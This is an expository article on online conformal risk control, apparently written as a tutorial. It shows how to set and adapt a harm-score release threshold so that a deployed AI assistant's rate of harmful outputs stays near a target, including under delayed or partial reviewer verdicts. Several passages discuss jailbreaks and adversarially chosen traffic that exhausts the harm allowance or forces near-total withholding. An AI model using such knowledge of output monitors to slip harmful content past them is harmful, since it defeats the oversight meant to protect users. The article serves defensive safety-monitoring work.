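# Online conformal risk control for the rate of harmful outputs from a deployed AI system

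## What does it mean to bound the rate of harmful outputs, and what is conformal risk control?

Online conformal risk control is a family of statistical methods that keep the average error of a prediction system close to a level its operator chooses. They adjust a threshold each time the operator learns whether a past decision was an error. The guarantee holds without a model of the data or any understanding of the system, which makes these methods attractive for large language models. An operator might hope to use them to keep the rate of harmful outputs reaching users at or below some small level, whatever the users do.

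In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, Wang and Simeone (2026) trace the method back to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction turns a trained model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control replaces the event that the set misses the true answer with a general measure of loss. Both assume that past and future data are interchangeable. The online versions drop this assumption and instead adjust after every observed loss.

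### The stream, the loss and a hypothetical system

At each step t, a deployed model receives a request and produces an output. A scorer, often a separate classifier, gives the output a harm score s_t between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the output is more likely to be harmful. The system releases the output if s_t is at or below the release threshold λ and withholds it otherwise. Later, a person or a judge model may examine the output and return a verdict y_t, which is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if it was not. The loss L_t is 1 if the system released a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

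Commercial content filters already have most of these parts. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, each response gets a probability score and a severity score from 0.0 to 1.0, and the filter sorts each score into four levels from negligible to high. The operator then chooses whether to block at low and above, at medium and above, only at high, or not at all. This choice fixes a score threshold, but how many harmful outputs get through depends on the traffic and on how good the scorer is. Conformal methods try to set the threshold so that it controls the rate of harmful outputs.

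Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day. Its operator sets a target rate α of 1 harmful released output per 1,000 outputs, or 0.1%, which comes to 1,000 a day. Reviewers examine 2,000 outputs a day, drawn at random from the full million (including withheld ones), and each verdict arrives three days after the output. If the system runs exactly at its target, a day's review sample contains about two harmful releases. The system produces another three million outputs before the operator learns anything about today's, and 99.8% of outputs never get a verdict. Those outputs still count toward the long-run risk, which Wang and Simeone define over every round, including those whose labels the predictor never observes. A bound that covered only the reviewed outputs would be of little use.

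The rate also depends on the denominator. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, distinguishes the risk among outputs that the system emits from an "effective" risk over all requests, in which a withheld output counts as zero. The loss L_t uses the effective definition. If the assistant received a million requests, withheld half its outputs and released 1,000 harmful ones among the other 500,000, its effective rate would be 0.1%, but 0.2% of the outputs users saw would be harmful. The two rates are nearly equal for a filter that withholds only a few per cent of outputs.

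Under the effective version, a system that withholds everything has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of outputs withheld. If a fraction μ of outputs is harmful before filtering, the system must withhold at least μ − α of all outputs to meet the target. Kotte proves that the corresponding minimum for emitted risk is (μ − α)/(1 − α) when the loss can be as large as 1. If 0.5% of the assistant's raw outputs are harmful, both formulas give about 0.4%, or 4,000 withheld outputs a day. Only a scorer that identified harmful outputs without error could meet the target by withholding so few.

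### Three quantities that people call "the rate"

The long-run rate is the average loss over the whole stream, (L_1 + … + L_T)/T. The daily or weekly rate is the same average over one day or week. The next-output probability is the chance that the model's next output will be harmful and get through.

A system can meet a target for its long-run rate even if its daily rate and next-output probability are sometimes far above that target. Suppose the assistant releases no harmful outputs for 90 days, and then a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) spreads and it releases 10,000 a day for 10 days. Over the 100 days, that is 100,000 harmful releases out of 100 million outputs, a long-run rate of exactly 0.1%, which meets the target. But on each of the last ten days the daily rate was 1%, ten times the target, and for a request that used the jailbreak the next-output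 probability may have been close to 100%. Keeping every daily rate under 0.1% would also keep the long-run rate under 0.1%.

The probability that the next output is harmful can mean an average over all the requests that might come next, or the probability for the particular request that has just arrived. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that standard conformal guarantees hold only on average across requests, so some groups of inputs can have more errors than the target as long as others have fewer. They also prove that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee the individual kind for every possible distribution unless its answers are as uninformative as those of a rule that ignores the data.

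### Split conformal prediction, and why covering a score does not bound harm

Split conformal prediction is the simplest conformal method. If we sort the harm scores of 99 past outputs from lowest to highest and call the 90th score q, the next output's harm score will be at or below q with probability at least 90%. In general, with n past scores and an allowed miss rate α, q is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. More commonly, the sorted numbers are a model's past prediction errors, and q is the margin to put around its next prediction.

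This follows from ranking the new score together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 are interchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. The coverage does not depend on the quality of the scorer, so even a scorer too poor to give a useful band gives one that covers 90% of the scores.

Harmful outputs can become more common while the harm score stays inside the band 90% of the time, so this coverage is not a safety guarantee. Suppose 90% of the assistant's harm scores lie below 0.2 in one week, and 90% lie below 0.8 in a week after the jailbreak spreads. The upper edge of a well-calibrated band rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which keeps coverage at 90% even though far more harmful outputs reach users in the second week. A release threshold would have to move down in response to the same event.

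*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows that a method can meet its coverage target even when the model is often wrong, because a high enough threshold covers almost any score. Opoku and Banahene ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the exam benchmark MMLU and defined a risk score as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They counted a score above the current threshold as a violation and aimed for violations on 10% of steps. Every online method they tried met that target. But the model answered only 60.5% of the questions correctly, and the 90th percentile of its risk score was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four subject areas, so a threshold near the top of the scale was enough to cover 90% of scores. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 23.7% of the time and the 90th percentile was 1.000,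 so covering 90% of scores would take a threshold at the top of the scale.

A separate rule could have limited the harm in that setup. When the threshold rose above 0.5, the system was to take an action such as abstaining, looking something up or asking for review. On MMLU, the threshold was above 0.5 on at least 99.9% of steps, so the model would almost never have answered. Opoku and Banahene report this intervention rate separately from coverage, which seems right to me because the two measure different things.

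Bounding harm from the assistant therefore requires two things. First, crossing the threshold must trigger an action that prevents the harm, such as withholding the output. Sending the output to a reviewer after the user has read it doesn't reduce the loss. Second, the method must control a loss that uses verdicts to record harm, rather than one that records only where the score fell.

### Static conformal risk control

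*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) presents a static method for controlling such a loss. The method chooses one threshold from a labelled calibration set and keeps it fixed.

Let n be the number of calibration outputs with verdicts, and let k(λ) be the number of them that were harmful and had a harm score at or below λ, so that a threshold of λ would have released them. The rule picks the highest λ, from a fixed list of settings, for which

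(k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next output, which nobody has seen yet and which the rule treats as if it will be a harmful release. For a loss with some other maximum B, that 1 becomes B. (The original paper uses a parameter that becomes more cautious as it rises. A release threshold becomes more permissive, so the search runs in the opposite direction.)

Suppose the operator has three days of reviews (n = 6,000), and 30 of the reviewed outputs were harmful. The six lowest harm scores among those 30 are 0.08, 0.19, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.46. With thresholds in steps of 0.01, these are the candidates near the limit.

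| Release threshold λ | Harmful outputs released, k(λ) | Observed rate, k/n | Adjusted rate, (k + 1)/(n + 1) | Within the 0.1% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.067% | 0.083% | yes |
| 0.45 | 5 | 0.083% | 0.09998% | yes |
| 0.46 | 6 | 0.100% | 0.117% | no |

The rule selects a threshold of 0.45. At 0.46 the observed rate equals the target, and the adjustment for the unseen output raises it above the target. If 240 harmless outputs in the sample also scored above 0.45, the system would withhold 265 of the 6,000, or 4.4%. On a day's traffic that is about 44,000 outputs, eleven times the minimum of 4,000. The whole difference arises because the scorer ranks some harmless outputs above some harmful ones.

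To see why this works, suppose someone could also see the verdict on the next output, and chose the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 outputs within α. If the outputs are interchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The operator has to assume the worst about the missing verdict, so the operator's threshold is the same or lower. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the operator's expected loss is also at most α.

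The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as over the next output, so any single calibration can give a rate above the target. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 1,000 images with a 10% target for the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

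The spread is much wider relative to the target when the harm is rare. If the assistant's outputs are independent draws and its harm scores have no ties, the true rate at the selected threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 5,995. Its mean is almost exactly 0.1%, but the true rate exceeds 0.1% in about 45% of calibrations. The middle 90% of calibrations give rates from 0.044% to 0.175%, or roughly 440 to 1,750 harmful releases a day. An operator who wants confidence in the threshold actually in use needs a different guarantee, one that holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. Methods that provide this guarantee are more conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the risk under these methods approaches the target at a rate of 1/√n, compared with 1/n for conformal risk control.

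The argument also requires the loss to be bounded and monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it. The 0-or-1 loss L_t meets both conditions, and withholding everything brings it to zero. The share of released outputs that are harmful, which Kotte calls emitted risk, is not monotone. Loosening the threshold may admit 300 more harmless outputs and no harmful ones, which lowers the share. Without monotonicity, the plain rule can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value under the rule is arbitrarily close to its maximum.

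Later work relaxes the monotonicity condition but gives weaker guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. Monotonicity keeps the choice of threshold stable when one more data point is added, and this stability gives risk control, so other stable procedures would also work. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) choose the threshold from a grid of m values and show that the risk can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 6,000 verdicts, that expression is about 2.8% before any constants. An excess of that size may be tolerable with a target of 10%, but it makes the guarantee useless with a target of 0.1%, which is a good reason to keep the monotone loss L_t.

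### Exchangeability and drifting traffic

The most important assumption is exchangeability, which the word "interchangeable" has stood for so far. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are items drawn at random without replacement from a fixed collection, even though those draws depend on one another.

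The second case describes the assistant's reviews. Reviewers pick 2,000 of Monday's outputs at random, so these are exchangeable with the other 998,000 from that day, and a threshold calibrated on them would carry a valid guarantee for Monday's traffic. But the verdicts arrive on Thursday, after Monday's outputs have gone out, and random sampling on Monday doesn't make the sample exchangeable with Thursday's outputs.

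Thursday's traffic can differ in several ways. The requests may change, and Opoku and Banahene mention new users, new topics and kinds of request that were rare when the operator first measured the risk. The outputs may also change while the requests stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the quantization (the numerical precision at which the model runs) or temperature (the randomness of its sampling) alters the score distribution even on a fixed task. Prompt wording can have the same effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold from one prompt template gave a risk of 0.203 on another, against a target of 0.10. The relation between harm score and harm can also change, for instance when the operator rewrites its content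 policy and reviewers start to judge the same output differently.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much coverage can be lost to a drift of a given size. The size is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For independent data, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction can fall by up to about twice the average distance between the distributions of the calibration points and that of the new point. Conformal risk control with a 0-or-1 loss is a form of conformal prediction, so the same limit applies to the assistant. If Thursday's traffic lies at a distance of 1% from the calibration data, the rate of harmful releases could be as high as 2.1%, or 21 times the 0.1% target.

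That is a worst case. In a milder one, a new jailbreak accounts for 1% of requests, and the harmful outputs it produces score below 0.45. This jailbreak alone would lead to 10,000 harmful releases a day. That 1% is ten times an error target of 0.1%, though it would be only a tenth of a 10% target.

If the operator knew how the new traffic differed from the old, it could reweight the calibration data to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of their method that does this, but they list the need for such knowledge among its main limitations. The operator of a public assistant will seldom have that knowledge before the verdicts come in, which is the reason to adjust the threshold in response to the verdicts.

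## How can a one-step rule hold the long-run rate with no assumption about traffic?

An online rule can hold the long-run rate because it ties the threshold to a running count of past errors. Each harmful release lowers the threshold by a fixed amount, and every other output raises it by a much smaller amount. If harmful releases kept exceeding the target rate, the threshold would fall until the system released nothing, and the excess would stop growing. This argument requires no model of the traffic, but each verdict must arrive before the system handles the next output, which makes this a one-step rule.

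### Adaptive conformal inference

The rule first appeared as a method for prediction sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, started from split conformal prediction and let its allowed miss rate vary. At step t, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses a working error level α_t. Once the true answer is known, err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the level changes to

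α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. Suppose the target is 10% and γ is 0.005, the value in their experiments. A miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level holds steady only when about one prediction in ten misses.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed level had clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, where the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the rule's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent errors at a 10% rate.

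### The proof by summation

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss, and the next update raises the level. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss, and the next update lowers the level. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so the level never goes more than γ below 0 or above 1.

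The second step adds up the updates from 1 to T. Every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and leave

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ[αT − (err_1 + … + err_T)].

The left side can be no larger in size than max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ. Dividing by γT gives

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. That allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.18 percentage points after 100,000. Opoku and Banahene calculate a bound of 2.0 points for their stream of MMLU questions and 4.3 points for their stream of TruthfulQA questions. They also prove that the bound is the same however the method weights past data, so meeting the long-run target is not evidence that the weighting is good.

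The proof uses no probabilities. It treats the errors as an arbitrary string of zeros and ones, so it holds even if an adversary who knows the rule, the step size and the current level chooses the string. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a setting of this kind for language models, in which an adversary picks each question and its correct answer and the system decides whether to answer or abstain. Under ACI, each miss the adversary causes widens the next set. After enough misses the set contains everything, and no further miss is possible until hits have raised the level again.

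The guarantee therefore depends on sets too wide to be useful, and these can be common. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) tested ACI on half-hourly electricity demand with a neural-network forecaster. ACI's sets covered 89.9% of outcomes against a target of 90%, but at least a tenth of them were infinitely wide. For a content filter, the equivalent of an infinitely wide set is withholding every output.

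### From missed answers to harmful outputs

ACI controls how often a prediction set misses the true value. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extends the update to any bounded loss. It adjusts a caution parameter θ by the rule θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(l_t − r), where l_t is the latest loss and r is the target. Its main theorem bounds the gap between the average loss over T steps and the target by a constant divided by T. Like the bound for ACI, this holds for every data sequence. The guarantee requires that, whatever the data, the most cautious setting gives a loss below the target and the least cautious setting gives a loss above it. In one test, the method put error bands on distances that a model estimated from a car's camera, with a target of 20% of pixels falling outside their bands. The average over 2,000 frames was 20.00%.

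A release threshold meets the first requirement, because withholding everything always gives a loss of zero. It fails the second, because releasing everything gives a loss of 1 only when the output is harmful. If 0.05% of the hypothetical assistant's raw outputs were harmful, no threshold could raise its harmful-output rate to the 0.1% target, so the average loss would not converge to the target and the two-sided theorem's guarantee would not hold.

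The operator doesn't need the theorem's lower bound, which only rules out too little harm. The upper bound still holds without it because its proof uses only the cautious end. Feldman and colleagues prove a one-sided theorem like this for several losses at once. In the camera test, they added a second target, that the centre of the image should be badly covered in at most 10% of frames. When they controlled only the overall miss rate, the centre was badly covered in 17% of frames. With both targets, that figure fell to 9.9%, and the overall share of missed pixels fell to about 14.4%, well below its 20% limit, which a one-sided guarantee allows.

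### The bound for a release threshold

For the assistant, the update becomes

λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t − η(L_t − α)).

The minimum clips the threshold at 1, where the system already releases everything because no harm score exceeds 1. The threshold has no lower limit, so it may dip slightly below 0, where the system releases nothing because no harm score is negative.

The threshold falls only after a harmful release, which can happen only if λ_t was at least 0, and it then falls by η(1 − α). So it never drops below −η. The clip can only make the new threshold lower than the plain update would, which means that

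λ_{t+1} ≤ λ_t − η(L_t − α)

at every step. Adding these inequalities from 1 to T cancels the intermediate thresholds, as before:

η(L_1 + … + L_T − αT) ≤ λ_1 − λ_{T+1} ≤ λ_1 + η.

Dividing by η gives the one-sided bound,

L_1 + … + L_T ≤ αT + (λ_1 + η)/η.

Suppose every output gets a verdict immediately, the threshold starts at 1 and η is 0.01. The excess is then at most 1.01/0.01 = 101 harmful outputs, however long the system runs. On the first day, the assistant releases at most 1,101 harmful outputs out of a million. Over the first 100 days, it releases at most 100,101 out of 100 million, a rate of 0.1001%. If the threshold starts at 0.45, the value that static calibration selected, the excess is at most 46.

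Traffic can use up all of this excess. If the first 101 outputs are all harmful and all score 0, the assistant releases every one. After 100 releases the threshold is 0.001, which still lets the next output through, and the 101st release lowers it to about −0.009.

We can think of λ/η as an allowance of harmful outputs. It starts at its maximum of 100. Each harmful release subtracts 0.999, and any other output adds 0.001. Network engineers use the same arithmetic to limit traffic, in a scheme called a token bucket.

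An adversary who cannot push the long-run harm rate above the bound can still make the assistant nearly useless. Suppose a jailbreak works on 1% of requests and the scorer gives the resulting outputs lower scores than almost everything else. Any threshold high enough to release ordinary answers then also releases harmful ones at ten times the target rate of 0.1%. To meet the target on average, the threshold can be that high for only about a tenth of the traffic, and the assistant must withhold nearly everything the rest of the time.

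The rule also raises the threshold when the harm rate is below the target. If 0.5% of raw outputs are harmful and traffic is stable, the threshold rises until about 1,000 harmful outputs a day get through. The operator should therefore expect a rate close to the target, and one who wants fewer than 1,000 a day should choose a smaller α. The operator could also set a lower ceiling on the threshold. Replacing the 1 in the update with 0.45 keeps the proof valid, provided the threshold starts at or below 0.45.

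### Why the threshold needs a ceiling

The bound on the total would hold without the clip, but the harm could be concentrated in a short period. In the earlier example, 90 quiet days are followed by a jailbreak that causes 10,000 harmful outputs a day. An unclipped threshold would rise by 0.00001 on each of the 90 million outputs in the quiet period, from 1 to 901. All values above 1 release the same outputs, but the higher the threshold rises, the longer it takes to come back down. Once the jailbreak spread, the threshold would fall by 90 a day and take ten days to return to 1, and until then the assistant would release every harmful output. With the clip, the threshold is 1 when the jailbreak arrives, and the assistant releases at most 1,101 harmful outputs on any one day.

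Control engineers call this problem integrator windup. An integrator is the part of a controller that adds up past errors. If it keeps adding after the equipment has reached its physical limit, the controller responds late when conditions change. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) describes the usual remedies, which include limiting the integrator's output and freezing the integrator once the equipment reaches its limit. The comparison is exact because, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani show, the unclipped update is a running sum of past errors multiplied by the step size.

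Clipping the threshold at the bottom would be a mistake, because it can break the bound. Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, derive an exact formula for a version of ACI clipped at both ends. In terms of the release threshold λ, the excess equals (λ_1 − λ_{T+1} − U + L)/η, where U is the total amount the upper clip has taken off the threshold and L is the total amount the lower clip has added to it. The upper clip can therefore only reduce the total harm. But if the lower clip stopped the threshold at 0 and the scorer gave some harmful outputs a score of exactly 0, the assistant would keep releasing them indefinitely.

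For the same reason, ACI loses its guarantee if a user caps its sets at a finite width. In a test on Amazon's share price, with a large step size and a neural-network forecaster, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a capped version missed up to 21 times in a row. When they moved the threshold directly, without a cap, the longest run of misses was 9.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step gives a tighter bound but a less stable threshold. Here is that tradeoff for the assistant, with a target of 0.1% and a starting threshold of 1.

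| Step size η | Largest possible excess | Fall after one harmful release | Outputs needed to climb from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.0999 | 10,000 (14 minutes) |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.00999 | 100,000 (2.4 hours) |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.000999 | 1,000,000 (1 day) |
| 0.0001 | 10,001 | 0.0000999 | 10,000,000 (10 days) |

With a step of 0.1, three harmful releases in quick succession lower the threshold from 0.45 to 0.15, and the assistant starts withholding many harmless answers. Such a cluster can occur by chance. If harmful releases occur independently at the target rate, about 8% of stretches of 1,000 outputs contain three or more. A step of 0.0001 permits ten days' quota of extra harmful outputs, and the threshold may need ten days to recover after an attack. A step of 0.01 seems a sensible compromise for this system, since it permits only 101 extra harmful outputs, a tenth of a day's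 quota.

In every row, it takes 999 other outputs to undo the fall from one harmful release, because the ratio of the fall to the rise doesn't depend on the step size. With a 10% target, it would take nine. Step sizes that worked in experiments with 10% targets may therefore behave quite differently when the harm is rare.

Theory only partly helps in choosing the step size γ. In a model where the ideal working level drifts, Gibbs and Candès find that their error bound is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of the distance the ideal level moves in one step. Nobody knows that distance in advance. Feldman and colleagues instead tried eight step sizes from 0.025 to 0.35 on 3,000 earlier data points and kept the best. An operator could do the same with logged traffic, though a step size chosen that way may not suit the next jailbreak.

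A fixed step also has a drawback when nothing drifts, because the threshold moves after every output and never settles. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) relate this drawback to how tight the guarantee is. Even under the ideal fixed threshold, the number of harmful releases would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)T). For the assistant, that is 32 after one day and 100 after ten. A rule that always keeps the total within about 100 of its target, above or below, must keep departing from the ideal threshold to cancel out this chance variation. Gui and colleagues prove that a guarantee need not raise the order of magnitude of the error on stable data if it lets the total deviate from its target by an amount that grows at least as fast as √T.

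In their analysis, the looser of the two sides determines the result, so a limit that applies only from above can in principle avoid the extra penalty. Their construction keeps an ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the total is about to leave the permitted range. Applied to the assistant, it would use a calibrated threshold and withhold everything whenever the allowance ran out. This would give the same kind of upper bound, but the service would stop abruptly. Moving the threshold gradually makes the assistant withhold its highest-scoring outputs first.

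### Three changes to the basic update

Conformal PID control is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering. The proportional part is the update described above. The integral part adds a correction based on the total of all past errors, which grows steeply as that total nears a limit. A second model, which forecasts where the threshold should go next, replaces the derivative part. The long-run guarantee holds for any bounded forecast, however poor, because the integral part eventually overrides it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. In one ten-week stretch of the winter wave, the original forecast intervals missed eight times and the PID intervals three times, but the PID intervals were wider over the whole period (858 deaths on average, against 625).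 A forecast could help the assistant if, say, jailbreak attempts rose every weekend, but it only adds noise when there is no pattern to find. The integral part sums errors over the entire history, so it needs its own protection against stored credit.

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if the step shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, the threshold converges to the correct quantile on independent draws from one distribution. With a fixed step, coverage on the same data returns to 0% and to 100% infinitely often. However, the long-run bound is weaker with a shrinking step, since the total excess can reach (1 + η_1)/η_T for scores between 0 and 1. The same expression holds for the clipped release threshold. If the assistant's step starts at 1 and shrinks as t^−0.6, the excess after 100 days could be about 126,000 harmful outputs,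 more than the 100,000 that the target allows. Small steps also respond slowly to a new jailbreak. The operator can reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift, and the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the step never gets too small. For a target as low as 0.1%, a fixed step still looks like the better choice to me.

Running several step sizes together avoids having to pick one. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) does this with dynamically-tuned ACI, or DtACI, which runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. After every outcome, it gives more weight to the copies whose levels were closer to correct and returns a little weight to all of them, so that a copy with low weight can regain it. The level in use is the weighted average, or a random pick by weight.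 In simulations with abrupt shifts, DtACI changed its effective step faster than an earlier method that weighed all history equally. The exact long-run guarantee holds only if two weighting parameters shrink to zero, and Gibbs and Candès advise against that when the pace of drift may change. With constant parameters, they saw long-run rates slightly off target, but not by enough to matter in their examples. An offset that is negligible for a 10% target could be large for a 0.1% target. DtACI also needs more verdicts. The basic rule needs none for a withheld output, because the loss is zero either way, but DtACI also evaluates thresholds that were not used, which requires knowing whether withheld outputs were harmful.

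### The conditions behind the bound

The bound of 101 extra harmful outputs depends on four conditions.

- Verdicts are immediate. The proof lets the threshold fall at most one step below 0, and this fails if the system keeps releasing outputs while verdicts are pending, as the assistant does for three days.
- Verdicts are complete. Every released output must get one. The assistant's reviewers see 0.2% of outputs, so if the operator counted the rest as harmless, a jailbreak that caused 10,000 harmful releases a day would add only about 20 to the count. That is far below the 1,000 a day that the rule allows, and the threshold would stay at 1.
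- Verdicts are correct. The sum limits recorded harm. If reviewers overlook half of the harmful releases, the true number can be about twice the bound.
- A safe setting always yields zero loss. Withholding everything qualifies only if the message that replaces the output is itself harmless, and only if the system can still stop the output. A filter that checks an email after an AI agent has sent it has no such setting. The theorems of Feldman and colleagues ask only for a loss below the target at the safe end, but they ask for it on every single output, and for a loss of 0 or 1 that means zero.

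## What changes when verdicts arrive late?

The long-run guarantee still holds when verdicts arrive late, but it allows extra harmful outputs, up to the number the system can release during the delay. For a forecaster who predicts daily electricity demand a week ahead, that means up to about seven extra errors. The hypothetical assistant produces a million outputs a day and waits three days for verdicts, so it could release up to three million extra harmful outputs.

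### The delayed update, step by step

Let h be the number of steps from one output to the first later output whose threshold can take its verdict into account. If every verdict arrives before the next output, h is 1 and the one-step rule applies. With a longer delay, the threshold stays where it is until a verdict arrives, and the usual correction then applies to the current threshold:

λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t − η × [sum of (L_s − α) over all outputs s whose verdicts have just arrived]).

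Suppose h is 3, the step size is 0.2, the target is 10% and the threshold starts at 0.3. Every output is harmful and has a harm score of 0.05.

| Output | Threshold in use | Released? | Verdict that arrives before the next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | yes | none |
| 2 | 0.30 | yes | none |
| 3 | 0.30 | yes | output 1, harmful release |
| 4 | 0.12 | yes | output 2, harmful release |
| 5 | −0.06 | no | output 3, harmful release |
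| 6 | −0.24 | no | output 4, harmful release |
| 7 | −0.42 | no | output 5, withheld |
| 8 | −0.40 | no | output 6, withheld |

With immediate verdicts, the threshold would have gone from 0.30 to 0.12 to −0.06, and the system would have released two harmful outputs instead of four. The delay also makes the rule overshoot. By output 5 the system has stopped releasing anything, but the verdicts on outputs 3 and 4 arrive later and push the threshold down to −0.42. It then climbs back at 0.02 per output.

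### Where the extra term comes from

The proof for immediate verdicts relied on the threshold never falling more than one step below 0. With a delay it can fall further, but never below −hη. Once the threshold is below 0, the system releases nothing and causes no new losses, so only verdicts on earlier releases can still lower it. There are at most h of these, counting the one that first took the threshold below 0, and each lowers it by η(1 − α), which is at most η.

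Adding up the updates as before, and waiting for the last verdicts to come in, gives

L_1 + … + L_T ≤ αT + λ_1/η + h.

Dividing the excess by T gives two terms. The learning term, λ_1/(ηT), is the excess that accumulates while the method finds the right threshold, and a larger step size reduces it. The delay term, h/T, doesn't depend on the step size.

No update rule can remove the delay term without withholding more outputs or assuming something about the data. If a rule releases h outputs before any of their verdicts arrive, all h may be harmful. This can happen at any point, because a long period without harmful outputs leaves the threshold at 1, at which every output is released.

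### Three bounds compared

Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, prove a bound of this kind for forecasts made h steps ahead. They track the running excess of errors over the target. If that excess was already large h steps ago, the threshold used for the newest forecast was cautious enough to rule out an error. Otherwise, the last h steps can have added at most h errors. Corollary 1 covers any scores between −b and b and any starting threshold q_1.

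Wang and Simeone allow the delay to vary from one output to the next, up to a known maximum d_max, and let the loss take any value between 0 and 1. They count a verdict that arrives before the next output as having a delay of 0, so their d_max + 1 corresponds to h. Their bound also covers the outputs still awaiting a verdict at time T, whereas Wang and Hyndman average over only the T − h forecasts whose outcomes are known.

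El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a different rule. In the first two papers, each verdict moves the one threshold that all later decisions share. El Halabi and Brandt instead correct the working level that produced the judged forecast, and use the result for the forecast h steps later:

α_{t+h} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

We can compare the three bounds over 10,000 steps with a delay of 10, a step size of 0.01, scores between 0 and 1, and a target of 10%. The shared threshold starts at 0, and the working levels start at 0.1.

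| Source | What a verdict moves | Largest gap between average error and target | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Hyndman | one shared threshold | (b + \|q_1\| + ηh)/(η(T − h)) | 0.011 |
| Wang and Simeone | one shared threshold | B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T | 0.011 |
| El Halabi and Brandt | one of h separate levels | h × max(α_1, 1 − α_1)/(γT) + h/T | 0.091 |

Here B is the highest possible score. Over the 10,000 steps, the number of errors may differ from its target by about 110 with the shared threshold and by 910 with the separate levels. The delay accounts for only about 10 errors in each case.

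### Why interleaving multiplies the learning term

With a delay of 5, the level for step 6 depends only on what happened at step 1, and the level for step 11 only on steps 1 and 6, so these steps form a chain. Steps 2, 7 and 12 belong to another, and there are five chains in all, none of which uses verdicts from the others. Within a chain, each verdict arrives before the next decision, so every chain is an ordinary run of adaptive conformal inference and the one-step proof applies to it unchanged.

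The drawback is that each chain has to learn its own threshold, whereas a shared threshold is learned only once. In the worked case, one chain can drift from its target by 0.9/0.01 + 1 = 91 errors, so ten chains can together drift by 910.

Most of that 0.091 allows for too few errors, because a level that starts at 0.1 can rise much further than it can fall. Each chain can exceed the target by 11 errors, for a total of 110 across the chains, while a single shared level with the same start could exceed it by 20. The learning part of this excess is still ten times larger with interleaving (100 errors against 10).

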